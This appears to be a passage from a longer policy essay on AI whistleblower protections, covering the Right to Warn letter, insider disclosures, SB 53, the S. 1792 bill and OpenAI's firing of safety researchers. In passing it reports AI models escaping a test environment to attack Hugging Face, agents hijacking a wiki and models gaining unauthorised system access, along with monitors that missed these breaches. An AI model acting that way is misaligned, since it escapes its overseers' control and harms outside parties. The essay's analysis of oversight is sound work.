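On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to AI companies. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only then-current employee of either company to sign by name.

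The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, enforce none, and not punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. They would create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
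4. They would not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the first request. It replied to the letter by pointing to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new safety committee that included board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. A company hotline meets only part of the second request, which also asked for a route to regulators and an independent body. The fourth request went furthest because it would excuse some breaches of confidentiality. It would probably have covered Wigand's television interview, since he had already raised the coumarin problem inside the company.

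The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are inadequate because they "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried the signatories "are not yet regulated". Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that finds its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks, releases it with safeguards that its own staff consider easy to evade, and misrepresents the test results in public. They think it highly uncertain that this would be illegal, so an employee who reported it might have no protection. By contrast, Wigand's central allegation was that Sandefur had lied to Congress under oath, which is a crime regardless of how cigarettes are regulated.

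### Evidence and forecasts

The letter contained no revelation comparable to the Yeaman memo. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) said that anyone who hoped for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed. In the New York Times that day, Kokotajlo made one specific complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. This is a fair excuse, but outsiders still can't tell which signatories are hiding something serious and which have only a general worry.

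William Saunders, another signatory, was more specific before a Senate subcommittee that September. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) said that for long periods OpenAI had security weaknesses that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also said the company had repeatedly put release ahead of rigorous testing. His security claim is the nearest equivalent to Wigand's testimony, because it describes past conduct and conflicts with OpenAI's public claim to take security seriously. But he produced no documents to support it, and most of his statement was about what more powerful systems might do.

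Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, relied even more on forecasts when he resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

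Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested so, unlike Kokotajlo, he lost it regardless of what he said afterwards. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared that it would have to later.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), wrote the next day that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) notes that this was a personal estimate and that many serious researchers put the figure far lower. Two months earlier, Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist had joined more than 1,100 AI company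 employees in asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, Fortune (2026) reported.

AI staff may therefore seem to have nothing to expose. Yeaman's memo did so much damage because Sandefur had sworn the opposite. An AI employee who warns that the technology could kill everyone contradicts nobody if senior people at the company already say the same. A forecast is also harder to check, because no file can confirm a 10% chance of extinction the way other company files can confirm what Brown and Williamson knew in 1963.

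### Extinction talk as an industry strategy

Some critics use the tobacco comparison against the people who give these warnings. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, recalls that American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer unwelcome findings by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives protect themselves differently, by drawing attention to possible catastrophes. In his view, this makes documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look minor and lets the companies present themselves as the only ones able to control their creations.

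As evidence, he notes that in March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the industry's warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

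The sequence also fits the simpler explanation that executives believe the warnings but will not stop while their rivals continue. Coxon described his colleagues this way. Historians can document the tobacco strategy from the industry's files, but Kayser-Bril infers the AI strategy from public statements and their effects. He doubts that the executives ever agreed on it in secret.

Coxon also fits the theory poorly. He told Axios he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", although he still owned equity in OpenAI. OpenAI's exit agreement fits the theory better, because a company could welcome general alarm about AI and still forbid complaints about its own conduct. If so, the most useful disclosures would be about particular events inside the companies.

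### What the companies kept to themselves

Grassley's letter cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI's safety team rushed its tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date in May 2024, and that employees admitted the process was "squeezed". In April 2025 insiders told journalists that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and had sometimes tested earlier versions than the ones it released. This disclosure is one of 16 anonymous disclosures from AI and technology companies that AIWI, which campaigns for whistleblowers, collected for the year to February 2026. AIWI did not ask the companies for comment, so its list is better evidence that insiders are talking than that every claim is true.

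In the strongest case, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The New York Times saw the messages and reported them on 29 September, in a passage that Marcus reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

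These emails resemble the tobacco papers more than anything in the Right to Warn letter does, because they date from before the harm and record what executives knew. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also left the warnings out of its 31 August reply to Representative Greg Casar, who was asking about the breach. This omission is less serious than a false answer under oath, but Congress still learned of the warnings from a newspaper.

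The employees also seem to have been right about the monitoring. In October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident through its new monitors, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. Such a replay overstates how well the monitors work, because their designers already knew about the attack, but it suggests that better monitoring could have given the company time to act.

OpenAI also reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and disclosed it only after independent researchers found out (Nolan, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, 2026). After Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, the company assured Casar that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented this. Casar (2026) replied that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate the claim while it withheld the logs.

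Brown and Williamson denied that smoking was dangerous and concealed the research that showed it was. OpenAI and Anthropic admit the general danger of AI, but they still have something to hide, because outsiders often cannot find out how carefully they handle that danger. An insider's opinion about extinction adds little to what Hubinger has already said in public, but an email or a test result can show whether a company took the precautions it claimed.

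Staff who reveal such details usually stay anonymous, but that may now be harder. In February 2026, according to AIWI, insiders revealed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents. The team gave it news articles based on leaks, and it identified which employees had access to the leaked information.

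## Which disclosures the law protects

An employee whom the company can identify needs legal protection from retaliation. Laws against retaliation protect a disclosure only if the person making it, its subject, and its recipient all qualify. An engineer who gives a newspaper proof of a crime may have no protection, only because a newspaper is the wrong recipient.

No single federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research institute, explains that Congress has protected particular groups, such as railway workers who report safety violations. Other workers depend on state statutes and on judge-made rules against dismissals that violate public policy. Even a lawyer often can't predict how a court will apply those rules.

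### California's two laws

California's law matters most because most frontier developers are headquartered there. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects employees who report conduct by their employer that they reasonably believe breaks a federal, state or local law. They may report it to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The section does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. It also lets employers act against staff who violate attorney-client privilege or reveal trade secrets.

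SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, covers some dangers that are not illegal. It applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its answers to the three questions are narrow:

- It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.
- They may report a breach of SB 53 itself, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". This means a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also cause the harm in a listed way: by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.
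- They may tell California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or fix the problem.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. An earlier draft covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, and LawAI thought that coverage was close to ideal. The final law excludes these groups and most of a developer's own engineers.

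Other changes made the law stronger. The final version lowered the draft's threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. The draft had also banned only a "rule, regulation, or policy" against whistleblowing, and LawAI warned that this wording would probably miss confidentiality agreements with individual employees. The final law also bans contracts that prevent whistleblowing.

SB 53 also indirectly helps engineers outside the safety team. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. A company that breaks these rules violates state law, and any employee can report that violation under section 1102.5.

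### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would protect far more people. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, at any company and in any job. They could report two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. William Saunders's Senate testimony about weak security at OpenAI would fit this definition well. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

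An employee would therefore not need to show that the company had broken a law, and a reasonable belief would be enough even if mistaken. But the danger alone does not count as a violation, so the employee must also reasonably believe that the company has failed to deal with it properly.

The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the US Attorney General, and any member or committee of Congress. It also protects reports to managers or others at the company who could investigate, and testimony in official investigations.

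An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had made no final decision after 180 days, and the employee had not delayed the case in bad faith, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill uses the burden of proof from an aviation safety law. The employee has to show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

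This rule matters because employers usually have another explanation for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites her case and argues that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

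An employee who won would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Under the bill's anti-waiver clause, no confidentiality agreement or company policy could remove these protections. Employers also could not force staff into private arbitration first.

None of this is law yet. Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate with two other Republicans and three Democrats on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the same day. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that this was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The original bill still appears to be in committee. If Congress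 does not pass the measure in some form before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, is a broad bipartisan draft that includes whistleblower protections. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI models to another bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). A containment rule would help whistleblowers even if it didn't mention them, because Californian employees can already report breaches of federal law under section 1102.5.

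### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law that takes effect at the start of 2027. New York's legislature removed whistleblower provisions from its law, the RAISE Act, before passing it, but the state's general labour law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois's general whistleblower statute uses a similar test and requires only a good-faith belief, as LawAI notes, so staff there do not have to rely on the state's new AI law, SB 315.

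European Union law protects disclosures to a wider range of recipients. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of its AI Act. Workers may go public if the authorities have not acted on their report, or if the workers have good reason to think the breach is an imminent danger to the public interest. This could protect a television interview, which neither California's laws nor S. 1792 would. But the disclosure must concern a breach of EU law, and the directive probably does little for a researcher employed in San Francisco.

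### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack. Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

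OpenAI suspected three safety researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. The expert was reportedly Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Greenblatt were set to auto-delete. That setting could hide a leak, but it is also an ordinary privacy precaution and doesn't show what anyone sent.

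The researchers answered on 8 October in a four-page letter, saying they had never shared confidential information outside the company and had acted within their roles when dealing with outside groups. They also denied being the source of a news article about how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor. They feared that their dismissals would frighten colleagues into silence and give OpenAI an excuse to end METR's work or restrict its access.

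Each of them had heard a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni had been negotiating a commitment between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*.
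- Wang said that the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she said that she had asked the IT department to remove it. By her account she opened one message by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI gave a fuller defence on 9 October, saying that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not specify the violations or connect the firings with METR.

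If Korbak and Balesni have accurately reported what managers told them, contact with outside safety groups was at least part of the reason. This would not prove that OpenAI wanted to suppress a warning, because a company can object to how an employee shared its designs without objecting to the employee's concern. Only evidence from OpenAI could settle what its motive was, and the company has not published any. The timing looked bad because, two days before the news broke, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

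On 29 October Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November.

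Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, declined to judge the firings without knowing what the researchers had shared. But Nolan reported that Bullock knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

### How the tobacco and AI cases would fare

The table shows how SB 53, and S. 1792 if Congress passed it, would treat an AI company employee who did today what each of these people did, or what OpenAI accused them of doing.

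| Act | S. 1792 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a federal regulator about a danger, as Wigand did | Covered | Covered only for safety staff, and only if the risk is catastrophic or the company broke SB 53 |
| Testifying in a state's lawsuit, as Wigand did | Probably covered | Unclear |
| Giving a television interview, as Wigand did | Not covered | Not covered |
| Copying privileged papers at an outside law firm and getting them to Congress, as Williams did | Probably not covered | Not covered |
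| Criticising the company in public, as Kokotajlo did | Not covered | Not covered |
| Sharing information with an outside evaluator, as OpenAI's researchers allegedly did | Probably not covered | Not covered |

Wigand would gain the most from S. 1792. He had already left Brown and Williamson when he spoke to the Food and Drug Administration, and the bill covers former employees. It forbids discrimination in "post-employment" terms, so an AI company could not cut off a former employee's severance pay or health insurance for talking to a regulator. The bill does not mention lawsuits, so it is less clear whether it would stop the company from suing.

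Wigand's testimony in Mississippi's case would probably count as assisting a law enforcement agency, since the state's attorney general brought the suit. SB 53 is harder to apply because it names California's attorney general but not those of other states, and it is unclear whether it protects people who have already left the company.

Even under the bill, CBS would have risked a claim of tortious interference over its interview with Wigand. The anti-waiver clause protects only the rights in the bill, which do not include talking to a journalist, so a confidentiality agreement could still forbid such an interview.

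Williams would have trouble claiming protection under S. 1792, which covers only "lawful" acts. Congress is an approved recipient, but he had copied privileged papers and probably passed them on in defiance of a court order. The bill also defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so it would bind the law firm that paid Williams but perhaps not the firm's client. SB 53 would not protect a clerk at an outside law firm, because he is not one of the developer's safety staff.

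Kokotajlo's case shows a larger gap in protection for public criticism. LawAI notes that the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements helped create political interest in protecting AI staff, but S. 1792 would void a non-disparagement agreement only where it stopped someone from making a protected disclosure, for example to Congress. The company could still try to enforce the rest of the agreement against someone who criticised it in a blog post.

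The dismissed researchers would have one argument under S. 1792, which protects reports to an individual "working for the employer" who seems to have authority to investigate misconduct. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, so Korbak could say that METR's staff qualified. A court might well answer that an independent evaluator does not work for the company it is examining. The argument is weaker still for Greenblatt, although OpenAI had briefly given Redwood access as well. The argument fails under SB 53, because a colleague who receives a report must also be one of the developer's covered employees.

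But if the three told managers at OpenAI that the company was failing to monitor dangerous models, S. 1792 would protect those warnings. SB 53 might already protect them if the danger was catastrophic or OpenAI had broken its own safety framework. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired the three for mishandling information anyway.

### Trade secrets, security and vague dangers

AI companies have good reason to fear a law that protects every disclosure. Under such a law, a rival could obtain a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) by hiring one engineer who had access to them. LawAI adds that companies would invest less in research if competitors could soon obtain the results.

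S. 1792 largely avoids this by protecting only disclosures made to the government or inside the company. Trade-secret law has had a similar exception since 2016, when the Defend Trade Secrets Act gave immunity to people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

But S. 1792 covers dangers that are not illegal, while the trade-secret immunity applies only to reports of a suspected violation of law. An employee who revealed a trade secret to warn a regulator about a legal but dangerous model might lack immunity. The company could argue that the disclosure was not a "lawful" act and that S. 1792 did not protect it either. Congress could close this gap by extending the immunity to any disclosure that the bill protects.

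A report can also be dangerous, because describing what a model can do may help someone copy or misuse it. LawAI suggests sending reports to a designated government office or hotline that can handle them securely. S. 1792 creates neither, and it lets AI company staff report to any member of Congress. Brown and Williamson could not recover its papers from Congress, and an AI company probably could not recover its documents either. Adding a secure reporting channel to the bill could address this risk.

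Protecting disclosures to outside evaluators would raise both worries, since a private group may be less able to keep secrets than a government office. Koch argues that without outside checks a company shares what it likes and hides the rest. One compromise would protect staff only when they speak to an evaluator the company has already appointed, and only about the matter under investigation. This might have covered Korbak's conversations with METR, but probably not private messages to Greenblatt about model designs.

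The last objection is that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague for a field where experts disagree so widely about risk. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal law has used the phrase for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. The word "specific" should also exclude a general forecast of extinction such as Jacob Coxon's. The phrase would be easier to apply to the warning two OpenAI employees gave executives about poor monitoring of particular models.

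This reply does not address the bill's requirement that a company "appropriately respond". AI companies have few settled standards for an appropriate response, so staff and executives will often disagree in good faith. But a court would only have to decide whether the employee's view was reasonable, not whether it was right.

Under SB 53, employees have to guess whether a risk could injure 51 people, even though the law's numbers look more precise. The law also leaves out serious dangers. LawAI imagines a model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives, while its developer publishes false test results. LawAI thought an employee who reported this would probably not be protected under the draft of SB 53, and the final law's list of harms does not include conventional explosives either.
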